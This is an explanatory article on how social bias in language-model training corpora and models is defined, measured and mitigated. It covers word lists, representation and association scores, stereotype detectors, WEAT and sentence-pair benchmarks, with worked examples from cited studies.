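# Measuring and mitigating social bias in language-model pretraining, including the replacement of biased terms with neutral ones

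## Social bias and the stages of building a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in context and can write text by choosing likely words one after another. It learns these probabilities from a very large amount of human writing, which reflects its writers' habits, including describing men and women, or Muslims and Christians, in different terms. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) defines social bias as disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural differences in power. Developers can look for such bias, and try to reduce it, at several points between collecting the text and releasing the model.

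### From corpus to assistant

Developers start with a corpus, the body of text on which the model trains. It can contain trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining, the first and longest phase, repeats one exercise over this text. Most commonly, the model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next word. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, write the prediction as p(w_t | w_0, w_1, …, w_{t−1}), the probability of the word at position t given all the words before it. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make that word slightly more probable.

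The GPT models train by predicting the next word. BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that still appear in much of the bias literature, train by filling in blanks. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) explains that random tokens are replaced with a placeholder and the model predicts what the placeholder hides. This difference affects how researchers can measure bias. They can blank out the pronoun in a sentence and directly read the probabilities a masked model assigns to "he" and "she", while a next-word model predicts each word only from the words before it.

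Neither training task separates facts from prejudices. If "she" follows "secretary" more often than "he" does in the training text, a model that predicts "she" makes fewer errors, so training strengthens that prediction.

Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can compare checkpoints to test how a bias grows or shrinks. Pretraining ends with a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both the training data and the checkpoints for its OLMo 3 model family. Post-training for OLMo 3 has three steps: fine-tuning on about 2.1 million instructions with model answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify.

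Post-training can change a bias substantially. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the base model and the checkpoint after each post-training step write short life stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the worker's gender. A second model then classified each character as male, female or neither. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the base model after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model wrote equal numbers of women and men for an occupation, the last increase would produce about three women for every man. The increase over the base model is clearer than the differences among the three later checkpoints, whose confidence intervals overlap heavily. Some of the initial increase may come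 from the prompts, since a base model needs the opening of a story to continue, while the other checkpoints received an instruction.

### Bias in the text and bias in the model

Data bias is a property of the corpus, and model bias is a difference in how the trained model describes or treats groups. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, take their definition of data bias from an international standard, which counts as bias any property of the data that, if nobody addresses it, leads to systems that work better for some groups than for others. They also separate what a reader can find in a single sentence from what appears only when someone counts over the whole dataset. A sentence that an old newspaper archive might contain illustrates the difference:

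> The chairman told newsmen that his secretary was hysterical.

Representation bias is the unequal presence of groups in a corpus, and it is measured by counting. This sentence adds three male terms and no female ones. A count using the gender word lists published by Görge and colleagues would find only two of the three, because the lists include "chairman" and "his" but not "newsmen".

A stereotype is a generalised belief about the traits or behaviour of a social group. The sentence does not state one, since it concerns a single secretary whose gender is not given. But "hysterical" has long been used to dismiss women, and if thousands of sentences put it near women or near secretaries, the model can learn an association that no single sentence asserts. Görge and colleagues call this an implicit stereotype and class it with the biases that only dataset-level measurement reveals. By contrast,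 toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or degrading language, can be visible in a single sentence, as when it contains a slur. "Hysterical" is demeaning, but it falls well short of the attacks, threats and incitement to hatred by which Gallegos and colleagues define toxicity.

A developer cannot infer a model's bias from the bias in its training data alone. Gallegos and colleagues note that training itself can amplify a skew and that the choice of what to optimise also matters. Fine-tuning OLMo 3, for example, more than doubled the odds of a female character, yet Gadhia and colleagues found that most mentions of the studied occupations in its fine-tuning data were associated with men. They also counted 2,412,130 female terms and 2,239,724 male ones in that data, but this 7.7% surplus does not explain the increase either.

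### Portrayal, treatment and an undefined word

Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm from biased systems. A system causes representational harm when it demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. A system causes allocational harm when it distributes jobs, loans or other opportunities unfairly. Some researchers add a category for systems that work less well for some people. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) uses the term "capability fairness" for performance that is equal across groups or differs for justifiable reasons. It also argues that representational harm often contributes to allocational harm but is damaging in itself.

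Evidence about one kind of harm does not show whether the other is present. A model that makes nearly every secretary a woman stereotypes the job, but it has to be tested on applications to find out whether it would also rank a male applicant lower. Even then, the usual metrics can mislead. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) compared common metrics with the allocation decisions that followed from the predictions of ten models on two tasks. Metrics based on the average gap between groups, or on the distance between their score distributions, did not reliably reveal unequal outcomes. This might happen when places are scarce, because two groups can have the same average score and still differ in how many of their members reach the top five.

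Much of the literature has been careless about which harms it addresses. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language technology and sorted them by the harm that motivated the work and the harm that the proposed technique addressed. About 16% gave a vague motivation or none, and 32% had no apparent ethical concern, often treating bias as a problem of system performance. Thirty papers cited allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it.

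The meaning of "bias" varied from paper to paper. Blodgett and colleagues found "racial bias" applied to numerical representations of words that place African American names near unpleasant terms, to sentiment classifiers whose scores change with the name in a sentence, and to toxicity classifiers that rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The toxicity case concerns people as authors, so a remedy for how a model writes about Black people would not address it. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which system behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the complaint about missing definitions, but cites Blodgett's surveys rather than offering a new count.

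### Biased compared with what?

A share or a probability shows bias only when compared with a standard. Three standards are in common use, and Gallegos and colleagues define each formally.

- **Equal shares.** In a context that should not favour any group, the terms for each group are equally likely: P(she | context) = P(he | context).
- **Real-world statistics.** The model's associations match those in a reference dataset, such as national labour statistics.
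- **No preference.** A word is equally likely whichever group the text mentions: P(chief executive | she) = P(chief executive | he).

The equal shares and no preference criteria can disagree, because equal shares uses the probability of each gender given an occupation, while no preference uses the probability of an occupation given each gender. Suppose a model writes 1,200 stories about people at work, 800 about men and 400 about women, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women are chief executives. Women are then 33% of the chief executives. The model meets the real-world statistics criterion, because women hold 33.0% of such posts in the United States, but it misses equal shares by 17 points. It also meets no preference, since 5% of the men and 5% of the women are chief executives. If the same 60 executives appeared among 600 men and 600 women, the rates would be 6.7% and 3.3%, and the model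 would fail no preference even though its portrayal of chief executives had not changed.

Real models are now far from that example. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) prompted each of six leading models 30 times to create "a CEO in the United States", and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. That is at least 44 percentage points above the labour statistics and at least 27 above equal shares. These outputs cannot show whether a model has no preference, because testing that requires varying the person's gender and observing which occupation the model gives.

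Zheng and colleagues argue that using any statistic as a standard requires a justification. Scoring a model against the current workforce rewards it for matching an outcome that barriers to training, hiring practices and discrimination helped to produce. They accept that aim for a workforce simulation or a historical reconstruction, but not as a default for invented characters. Equal shares also need a justification, because giving every religion the same share gives each member of a small religion far more weight than each member of a large one, and splitting a category in two raises the total share of the people in it. They prefer to give every resident of the country equal weight, which for gender means 49.8% women, almost the same as equal shares. The choice matters a great deal for race, religion and sexual orientation, where replacing the population target with equal categories moved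 the scores for individual test conditions by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Agreement with statistics can also be accidental. Touileb and colleagues scored RoBERTa on several hundred US occupations. The model gave men and women roughly equal shares (45–55%) in only 0.15% of cases but matched the census category in 42.81%. All of those matches were occupations that women dominate, so a model that favoured women for every job would get the same result. Averages over occupations also hide errors in the other direction. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of invented personas in 41 occupations, found women modestly overrepresented overall and men most overrepresented in manual jobs such as truck driver and electrician.

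The no-preference standard avoids labour statistics, but someone must still decide which words should be independent of group. "Pregnant", for example, should not be equally likely after "he" and "she". Liang and colleagues make a related point with a sentence about a man performing surgery. A fair model should give "doctor" the same probability if the sentence is about a woman, and that probability should stay high because the sentence mentions surgery. A correction that also removes the association between surgery and doctors damages the model's knowledge of hospitals.

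### What "neutral" means

Proposals to make training text neutral also face this difficulty, because "neutral" has three senses and an edit can make text neutral in one sense without making it neutral in the others.

**Not marking a group.** In this sense, neutral language omits needless information about who belongs to which group, as "firefighter" does and "fireman" does not. Blogett and colleagues write that people use gender-fair language in the hope that reducing asymmetries in how women and men are written about will reduce asymmetries in their social standing. Neutralizing the newspaper sentence in this way replaces "chairman", "newsmen" and "his", which gives "The chair told reporters that the secretary was hysterical." The reader no longer knows that the chair was a man or whose secretary it was. "Their secretary" could mean the chair's secretary, but it could also mean the reporters'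 secretary.

**Not insulting.** This sense requires replacing only "hysterical", perhaps with "very upset", and leaves every male term in place. If the chairman used the word, softening it hides the insult the newspaper reported, and if the secretary was hysterically funny, "upset" is wrong.

**Balanced across groups.** Balance is a property of the corpus, so no word in the sentence has to change. The corpus must show women chairing meetings, and men working as secretaries and losing their composure, about as often as the chosen standard requires. A developer might add a copy of the sentence with a chairwoman, newswomen and "her secretary". This would make the corpus more even, but it would also double the number of secretaries described as hysterical.

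Removing group terms does not produce balance. The word "secretary", for example, marks no gender, so it can stay under the first sense. Yet across the OLMo 3 checkpoints, the odds of a female character were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist. Removing group terms can even do harm. Gallegos and colleagues list "All lives matter", as a reply to "Black lives matter", among their examples of erasure. The objection to the phrase is that it names no group.

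A team's options for addressing social bias depend on which stage of building the model it controls. A developer who trains a model from scratch can edit the training corpus, while a company that licenses a finished model usually cannot.

| Stage | What one can measure | What one can change |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | How often each group appears; which jobs and traits occur near group terms; stereotyped or toxic passages | The text: replace terms, rewrite passages, add copies with swapped group terms, filter or reweight documents |
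| Training run | The same bias test at successive checkpoints | The training objective, the weight of each example, which parameters to update |
| Finished model | Probabilities of paired sentences; the people in generated text; decisions that rest on the model's output | Further fine-tuning, the choice of words during generation, the output after generation |

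## Measuring bias in the training text

A developer who controls the corpus can look for bias in it before paying to train a model. The usual procedure is to list the words that name each group, count them, record which other words appear near them, and then judge whether individual sentences are biased. The later steps all rely on the word lists, so a mistake in the lists can distort every result.

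### Listing the words that name a group

A program that searches for mentions of women needs to know which words count as mentions. "She" and "woman" are easy cases, but many others are not. Görge and colleagues, whose pipeline for finding and reducing data bias covers gender, age and religion, accept a word only if it meets six criteria:

- It labels the group or a person who belongs to it, as "Catholic" and "she" do.
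- Its spelling and form are correct.
- It points to only one group. "Monk" fails as a term for Buddhists, because Christians have monks too.
- It carries no stereotyped association. "Nurse" may not stand for women, however many nurses are women.
- It is simple. If a list contained both "male" and "male developer", a program would count one mention twice.
- It is not a name. A man called Markus may or may not be a Christian.

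The rule against associations prevents circular results in the later steps. If "nurse" were on the female list, every nurse in the corpus would count as a woman, and a test for a link between women and nursing would find one regardless of what the text said about nurses. Görge and colleagues also recommend including counterparts ("groom" with "bride") and both singular and plural forms, and adding words until the result stops changing.

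Few published word lists cover attributes other than gender, so the team had GPT-4.1 draft them. They gave it the criteria with some good and bad examples, and asked 15 times for 300 words per group. For gender, this produced 1,154 different female terms and 1,358 male ones. A program removed the words that never occurred in Small Heap, their test corpus of 50 million tokens from web pages, news and Wikipedia, and ranked the rest by frequency. A person then checked the 324 most frequent male–female pairs and kept 142, so without this check more than half of the pairs would have been unsuitable. For religion, ranking by frequency favoured vague words such as "community" for Christianity over precise ones such as "protestant", so the team kept the order in which the model had listed the words.

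Only one person checked the lists, and the published versions still break the rules. The Jewish list contains the surnames "Cohen" and "Levi", and the Hindu list contains "Chaturvedi", which the same paper gives as an example of a name the reviewer removed. "Ancient" counts as a term for old people and "elementary" as one for young people, so a page about ancient Rome adds to the count for old people. The gender list puts the male term first in every pair except "bride–groom" and "brides–grooms", so a program that relied on the order would count brides as men. Nobody could detect these errors from the final score, but a reader can find them by checking a random sample of matches, perhaps fifty for each of the most frequent words, and noting how many refer to a member of the group.

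A classifier can help check whether a keyword refers to a social group. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, for 97 keywords. They wrote a short definition for each keyword, such as "a person of asian race/ethnicity", and trained a small model to decide whether each match fitted it. The model accepted "Asian visitors" but rejected "Asian cuisine", "poor reviews", "female fireflies" and "Christian" as a photographer's first name.

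The small model learned from a larger one, Mixtral-8x22B, which had judged 1,000 sentences per keyword. Cohen's kappa between the two models was about 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People also labeled sentences for a few attributes, and kappa was between 0.56 and 0.70, both among the people and between people and models. The filter is therefore about as reliable as a human reader, but human readers often disagree about whether a word refers to a person's group.

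Filtering cannot recover mentions that the keywords miss. Udagawa and colleagues use one keyword per group, and their gender keywords are "female", "male", "nonbinary", "queer" and "trans". A sentence that contains only "she" or "woman" does not match. This shrinks the sample and also skews it, because writers choose "female" over "woman" in particular settings. One of the example sentences describes a "white female" by her height and weight, and the neutral words most typical of "white" in their results include "weighs", "pounds" and "inches". This suggests that many matches come from police descriptions. A developer can test for this by adding synonyms to one group's list and checking whether the results change.

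### Counting mentions

With the lists ready, a program counts how often each group's words occur. Görge and colleagues summarise the counts with the demographic representation score (DR), which they adapted from an earlier benchmark for model output. If M is the number of groups and share_i is group i's share of all the group terms found, then

DR = ½ × Σ |share_i − 1/M|

The score is 0 when every group has the same share. The sum includes each imbalance twice, once for the groups with too many mentions and once for the groups with too few, and the factor of ½ corrects for this. The score is the fraction of mentions that would have to move between groups to make the shares equal.

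*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reports keyword rates for the BabyLM corpus, which contains 100 million words of child-directed speech, children's books, subtitles and other text for training small models. Male terms made up 2.07% of the corpus and female terms 1.03%. The male share of gendered terms is therefore 2.07 / 3.10 = 0.668, and the female share is 0.332. Both are 0.168 away from one half, so DR is ½ × (0.168 + 0.168) = 0.168. In the paper's reconstruction of BERT's training corpus, the rates were 1.83% and 1.30%, which gives shares of 0.585 and 0.415 and a DR of 0.085, about half that of the BabyLM corpus.

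Scores for different numbers of groups are not directly comparable, because the maximum DR depends on the number of groups, M. DR is highest when one group receives every mention. That group's share is then 1 and the others have 0, so DR = ½ × [(1 − 1/M) + (M − 1) × 1/M] = 1 − 1/M. Görge and colleagues give the maximum as 1/M, which is correct only for two groups. Their own scores exceed 1/M for age (0.355 with three groups, where 1/M is 0.333) and religion (0.409 with five groups, where 1/M is 0.2).

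| Corpus and attribute | Largest group's share | DR | Maximum | DR as a percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM, gender | 67% (male) | 0.168 | 0.5 | 34% |
| Rebuilt BERT corpus, gender | 58% (male) | 0.085 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Small Heap, gender | 72% (male) | 0.216 | 0.5 | 43% |
| Small Heap, age | 69% (young) | 0.355 | 0.667 | 53% |
| Small Heap, religion | 61% (Christian) | 0.409 | 0.8 | 51% |

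Religion has the highest score in the table, but relative to its maximum it is slightly more balanced than age. The Small Heap rows come from different word lists than the first two rows, so a small gap between the two groups would mean little.

A single score also doesn't show which groups have a larger or smaller share of the mentions. Trhlik and colleagues report rates for Christian, Jewish and Muslim terms of 0.034%, 0.008% and 0.007% in the BabyLM corpus and 0.065%, 0.007% and 0.028% in the BERT corpus. DR is slightly better for BERT (0.317) than for BabyLM (0.361), but the Muslim share is twice as large in BERT (28% compared with 14%) and the Jewish share is less than half as large (7% compared with 16%). Anyone who reports the score should publish the counts beside it. The counts also show the volume of mentions, which DR does not measure. For example, deleting nine tenths of both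 the male and the female terms would leave the score unchanged.

The length of the word lists matters little. Görge and colleagues added words one at a time, starting with the most frequent, and after 30 gender terms each further word moved the score by less than 0.00001. Cutting each age list to 19 words changed DR by only 0.0083. Missing a few rare words therefore probably does little harm, but it also means that a few common words determine the result. If one of them is wrong, the score will still stabilize, but at a wrong value. Recalculating the score without each of the ten or so most frequent words in turn would show how much it depends on any one of them.

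The formula uses equal shares, 1/M for each group, as its standard. Görge and colleagues note that a developer can replace 1/M with each group's share of a population, so that the score measures how far the corpus departs from that population. They chose not to adjust for the number of words on each list. English has more words for Christians than for Buddhists, and they think adjusting for this would hide a real feature of the text.

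### Measuring associations

Counts of group terms show which groups appear in the corpus but not what they are associated with, so researchers also count how often these terms occur near words for occupations or traits. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) use a co-occurrence score C^o(g), which is the total number of words from group g's list in all the texts that mention occupation o. Dividing this score by the total for all groups gives g's share for that occupation.

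The stereotypical association score (STA) measures how far these shares are from a reference, such as 50% each, and averages the distance over all occupations. For a single occupation and an equal-shares reference, it is the same calculation as DR. Suppose sentences mentioning plumbers contain 90 male terms and 10 female ones, and those mentioning nurses contain 30 male and 70 female. The distances from 50% are 0.4 and 0.2, so STA is 0.3. STA doesn't show whether a share is above or below the reference, which can mislead when the reference changes. If the reference for nurses were a 90% female workforce, the nurse sentences would again score 0.2, but this time because they contain too few female terms.

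In a sample of Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens, Thaler and colleagues found an average STA of 0.25 over 220 occupations, with 0.37 for construction jobs and 0.01 for healthcare support. They point out that male terms are more common in the sample overall, so a job that the text links strongly to women can end up near an even split. The corpus may therefore contain stereotypes about care work despite the low healthcare figure.

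Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for the overall imbalance. It compares how often a group and a word occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI(g, w) = log [ P(g, w) / (P(g) × P(w)) ]

*Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) uses this formula on text that models wrote about politicians. A positive value means the word occurs with the group more often than it would if the two were independent, and a negative value means less often. "Pregnant" should have a high value for women, while "intelligent" would be near zero for every gender in an unbiased text.

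For example, a corpus might contain 1,000 sentences that each mention one gender, 700 male and 300 female, with the word "nurse" in 20 of each. STA with an equal-shares reference is then 0, which indicates no bias. But PMI, using natural logarithms, is log [0.02 / (0.3 × 0.04)] = log 1.67 = 0.51 for women and "nurse", and log [0.02 / (0.7 × 0.04)] = log 0.71 = −0.34 for men. A sentence about a woman is 2.3 times as likely to mention a nurse as a sentence about a man. The results differ because STA is calculated here against the equal-shares standard and PMI against the no-preference standard.

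PMI is unreliable for rare words. If "falconer" occurs once in the 1,000 sentences, in a sentence about a woman, its PMI for women is log (1 / 0.3) = 1.20, more than twice the value for "nurse". A list of the "most female" words sorted by PMI will therefore include many rare words that rank highly by chance. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) defines bias as the difference between a word's PMI with one group and its PMI with the other, and shows that an odds ratio approximates it. This is useful because an odds ratio has a standard confidence interval. For "nurse", the difference in PMI is 0.85 and the log odds ratio is 0.89. The odds ratio is 2.4, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 4.6. The forty sentences containing "nurse" therefore suggest a link with women, but they are too few to show how strong it is.

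Mixed corpora cause a different error. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) repeats an earlier warning that word co-occurrence tends to over-generalise when the texts are of different kinds. For example, a corpus might combine sports pages, with 900 sentences about men and 100 about women, and health pages, with 100 about men and 900 about women. If "injury" occurs in 10% of the sports sentences and 1% of the health sentences, regardless of gender, it appears in 91 sentences about men and 19 about women overall. That is nearly five times as many for men, although neither source treats men and women differently. Calculating the association separately for each source shows that the gap comes from the mix of texts.

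Co-occurrence counts also ignore grammar. In the newspaper sentence from the previous section, "The chairman told newsmen that his secretary was hysterical", "secretary" occurs with three male terms. A program would count this as evidence that secretaries are men, although all three terms refer to other people. Such errors may partly cancel out over millions of sentences, but they might not for a job that people usually mention with a boss of the other gender. Thaler and colleagues search for gender terms only within the sentence that names the occupation, which at least excludes pronouns from the rest of the document.

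### Judging how a sentence portrays a group

Strong word associations can reveal little about stereotypes. Udagawa and colleagues divided a word's probability in sentences about one group by its average probability across comparable groups. The highest-scoring words for "arab" were mostly names of places and peoples, such as "palestinian" and "lebanon". One of the top words for "white" was "supremacist", but it could score high whether the sentences praised supremacists, condemned them or reported on them neutrally.

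They therefore classified each sentence by regard, meaning whether it portrays the person or group positively, neutrally or negatively. Earlier regard classifiers had trained on template sentences such as "XYZ was regarded as …", which look little like web text. Udagawa and colleagues took 50,000 real sentences per keyword, had the model Mixtral-8x7B label them, and trained a small classifier on the labels. They then combined regard with word frequency. For a word w, a group a and a regard label r, the score is the smaller of two ratios:

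min [ p(w | a) / average over groups, p(r | w, a) / average over regard labels ]

Suppose a word occurs in 2% of the sentences about one group and in 0.5% on average over all groups, so the first ratio is 4. If 80% of the sentences that contain both the word and the group are negative, the second ratio is 0.8 divided by one third, or 2.4. The word's negative score for that group is the smaller of the two ratios, 2.4, so a word scores highly only if it is typical of both the group and negative sentences. In the Common Crawl sample, the top negative words for "arab" included "terrorist" and "attacks", and the positive ones included "generosity" and "hospitality".

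The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.91 overall and 0.82 averaged over classes and groups. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, with recall, the share of items needing a flag that received one. But two Mixtral models checked the test labels without human review, so these scores measure how closely the small classifier matches a larger model. If Mixtral rates some groups too harshly, the classifier will do the same and still score well. Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral's judgements may be biased.

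Their comparison with SeeGULL, a collection of nationality stereotypes rated for offensiveness, is a more independent check. They looked at the 500 highest-scoring words for each of 53 nationalities. Scoring by frequency alone recovered 25% of the listed negative stereotypes and 16% of the positive ones. Combining frequency with regard raised these figures to 47% and 25%, but a reader who went through all 500 words for every nationality would still miss more than half of the listed negative stereotypes.

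In the race and ethnicity class, "white" had the largest share of negative sentences, over 20%. This is weak evidence that the web is most hostile to white people, because writers often leave a white person's race unstated and mention it when race is part of the story, as in a report of a racist assault. In one of the team's examples, a man says that three white males attacked him. The classifier labels the sentence negative, which is correct by its own definition, but the sentence reports a crime and doesn't show that the writer is prejudiced.

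Udagawa and colleagues also used the labels to filter the text, removing negative sentences until they made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. The probability of "supremacist" in sentences about white people fell to 19% of its earlier value, and that of "terrorist" in sentences about Arabs fell to 46%, while the probabilities of "generosity" and "hospitality" rose slightly. So nearly half of the association between "arab" and "terrorist" came from sentences that the classifier did not consider negative. The team did not train a model on the filtered text, so it remains unknown whether a model would learn less of the stereotype.

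### Finding toxic and stereotyped sentences

Toxicity classifiers detect only abusive language. Trhlik and colleagues ran two existing classifiers over their corpora and labelled 3.12% of BabyLM sentences toxic and 0.55% hateful, against 0.95% and 0.34% in the rebuilt BERT corpus. They did not expect higher rates in BabyLM, which is meant to resemble what children hear, but they did find openly racist and sexualised terms in it. Part of the gap may arise because subtitles and conversation contain more swearing than Wikipedia does, and swearing is often not aimed at any social group. Such classifiers also tend to rate African-American English as more offensive than it is, which does the most damage when a developer deletes everything they flag.

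Many stereotypes are politely worded, so a toxicity classifier is unlikely to flag them. Görge and colleagues therefore built a separate two-step detector for sentences that contain a word from the group lists. In the first step, a 7-billion-parameter language model answers a series of questions about whether the sentence names a group, what it states about that group, and whether the statement is a belief about the group's behaviour or traits or a factual description. This step is meant to miss as few stereotypes as possible. In the second step, a 70-billion-parameter model describes how the sentence is worded, and a formula converts the description into a strength score from 0 to 1. A developer then removes the sentences that score above a chosen threshold.

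The second step builds on *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025), which takes its indicators from research on how people pass on stereotypes. A sentence transmits a stereotype more strongly when it refers to a whole group rather than an individual, uses a noun rather than an adjective, and describes a lasting trait rather than a single event. "Women can't drive in the rain" is strong on each count, while "She got lost in the rain" is weak because it reports one event involving one woman. The score is a weighted sum of the indicators, β₀ + β₁A₁ + … + βₙAₙ, with weights fitted to human rankings of stereotyped sentences. The generality of the group label had the most influence, followed by whether the label itself is insulting or flattering.

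Two people annotated 100 sentences for these indicators and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.96. Llama-3.3-70B matched their labels 81% of the time and GPT-4 83%. The models described the group label more accurately than the behaviour or trait attached to it. Nearly all of them also had trouble classifying the tone of the label, often because they rated the tone of the whole sentence instead. The fitted formula missed the human strength scores by 0.05 on average. That is about a seventh of the range of the human scores, which ran only from 0.35 to 0.7 once normalised, according to the later pipeline paper.

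Görge and colleagues then tested the full detector and three existing tools on two sets of human-labelled sentences. One was a cleaned selection of 237 sentences from StereoSet, a bias benchmark of short examples that people wrote for it. The other had 134 sentences from Small Heap. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that the team published for Small Heap.

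| Method | Accuracy on StereoSet | Accuracy on Small Heap | Stereotyped sentences found (of about 30) | False alarms (of about 104) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-V2, a stereotype classifier | 93.4% | 58.2% | 23 | 49 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety filter | 76.5% | 68.7% | 8 | 20 |
| Perspective API, identity attack score | 83.7% | 67.2% | 24 | 38 |
| Görge and colleagues, first step only | 93.4% | 68.7% | 26 | 38 |
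| Görge and colleagues, both steps | 93.1% | 79.9% | 18 | 15 |

ALBERT-V2, a classifier trained on artificial examples that included StereoSet, matched the best result on StereoSet but scored 35 percentage points lower on ordinary text. A developer could not have predicted this drop from its benchmark accuracy.

Accuracy is also a poor measure here because most of the sentences contain no stereotype. A program that called every sentence harmless would have scored about 77% on the Small Heap set. Four of the five methods scored lower, and the full detector scored only slightly higher. Its second step removed more than half of the false alarms but also discarded 8 of the 26 stereotypes that the first step had found. The detector's score is also somewhat inflated because the team chose the best threshold on the same 134 sentences. In a second test, on 150 age-related sentences that the first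 step had flagged, the best average F1 score was 60.1%, compared with about 50% for coin tosses.

On the whole of Small Heap, the first step flagged 36,681 of 555,767 relevant sentences, and the second kept 15,645 of those, or 2.8% of the relevant sentences. The published examples include clear successes, such as a claim that men have no interest in raising children, which scored 0.86, but also "he's a muslim somali immigrant", a plain description that scored 0.723. This may be because all of the formula's training sentences contained stereotypes. It learned to rank how strongly a stereotype is worded, and it relies on the first step to exclude sentences without one. The annotators also counted sentences that merely quoted a stereotype as stereotyped, so removing stereotyped sentences can also delete criticism of stereotypes.

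The detector misses other cases because it examines each sentence separately. Görge and colleagues give the example "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers." The second sentence contains the stereotype but no word from the lists, so the detector skips it. The same happens when a writer uses an insult for a group that the lists omit. The detector would examine the newspaper sentence because it contains "chairman", but "hysterical" describes the secretary, who has no gender label. Checking the flagged sentences by hand reveals only false alarms. To estimate how many stereotypes the detector misses, people have to read a random sample of the passages it did not flag, including those with no listed words, along with the surrounding text.

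## Measuring bias in a model and its checkpoints

Only testing a model can show what bias it has learned, because counts from the corpus show only what it could learn. Researchers can examine the numbers a model uses to represent words, the probabilities it assigns to sentences, or the text it writes. The stage of training limits which of these tests they can use, because a model can assign probabilities to sentences from the first step but cannot answer questions until much later.

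### Comparing word vectors

Word embeddings represent each word as a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, built the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on this property. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female first names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. The association of one word w is

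s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where the first mean covers every word a in A and the second every word b in B. The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all targets

Suppose the vector for "John" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the career words and 0.20 with the family words, so its association is 0.10. If the associations for "Paul", "Amy" and "Lisa" are 0.06, −0.08 and −0.04, the male mean is 0.08, the female mean is −0.06 and the standard deviation of all four associations is 0.073. The effect size is the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation, or 0.14 / 0.073 = 1.9.

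Caliskan and colleagues ran this test with eight names per gender on vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and found an effect size of 1.81. To check whether chance could explain this, they repeatedly regrouped the 16 names at random. The difference between the random groups exceeded the real one in fewer than one case in a thousand.

The effect size cannot exceed 2, so 1.81 means that the male and female names hardly overlap, but the gap between them could still be small. If every association in the example were a tenth as large, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and d would still be 1.9. The score is also relative, so male names could be closer to family words than to career words and still produce a high d, provided female names leaned toward family words even more strongly. Reports of d should therefore include the average cosines.

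WEAT suits embeddings with one fixed vector per word. A modern language model computes a new vector for a word in every sentence, so researchers have to supply a sentence, usually an artificial one such as "This is Amy". *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) describes the first attempt to extend WEAT in this way as inconclusive. The test remains useful for text, because a developer can train word vectors on a corpus before and after editing it, which takes little compute, and compare the associations.

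### Scoring pairs of sentences

Likelihood tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ in a few words. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) has 1,508 such pairs, collected from American crowdworkers and covering nine kinds of bias. Each pair makes the same statement about a disadvantaged group and an advantaged one. StereoSet, which has about 17,000 items on gender, profession, race and religion, usually keeps the group the same and changes the description. One item completes "Girls tend to be more … than boys" with "soft", "determined" or the deliberately meaningless "fish". For both benchmarks, the stereotype score is the percentage of items in which the model assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability, and 50 means no overall preference.

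The method for calculating these likelihoods affects the result. Nangia and colleagues illustrate theirs with "John ran into his old football friend" and the same sentence about Shaniqua. "John" is probably much more common in the training text, so the full probability of the sentence would partly measure the popularity of the name. They therefore leave the differing words visible and hide the shared words one at a time:

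score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | all other words in S)

The sum covers the shared words uᵢ, which here are "ran", "into", "old", "football" and "friend". A masked model such as BERT predicts each of them once in the sentence with "John" and "his" and once in the sentence with "Shaniqua" and "her", and the sentence with the higher total is counted as the model's preference. For StereoSet, BERT instead predicts the words that differ, and the test compares the probabilities of "soft" and "determined" in the blank. Nangia and colleagues object that a word can receive the higher probability merely because it is common.

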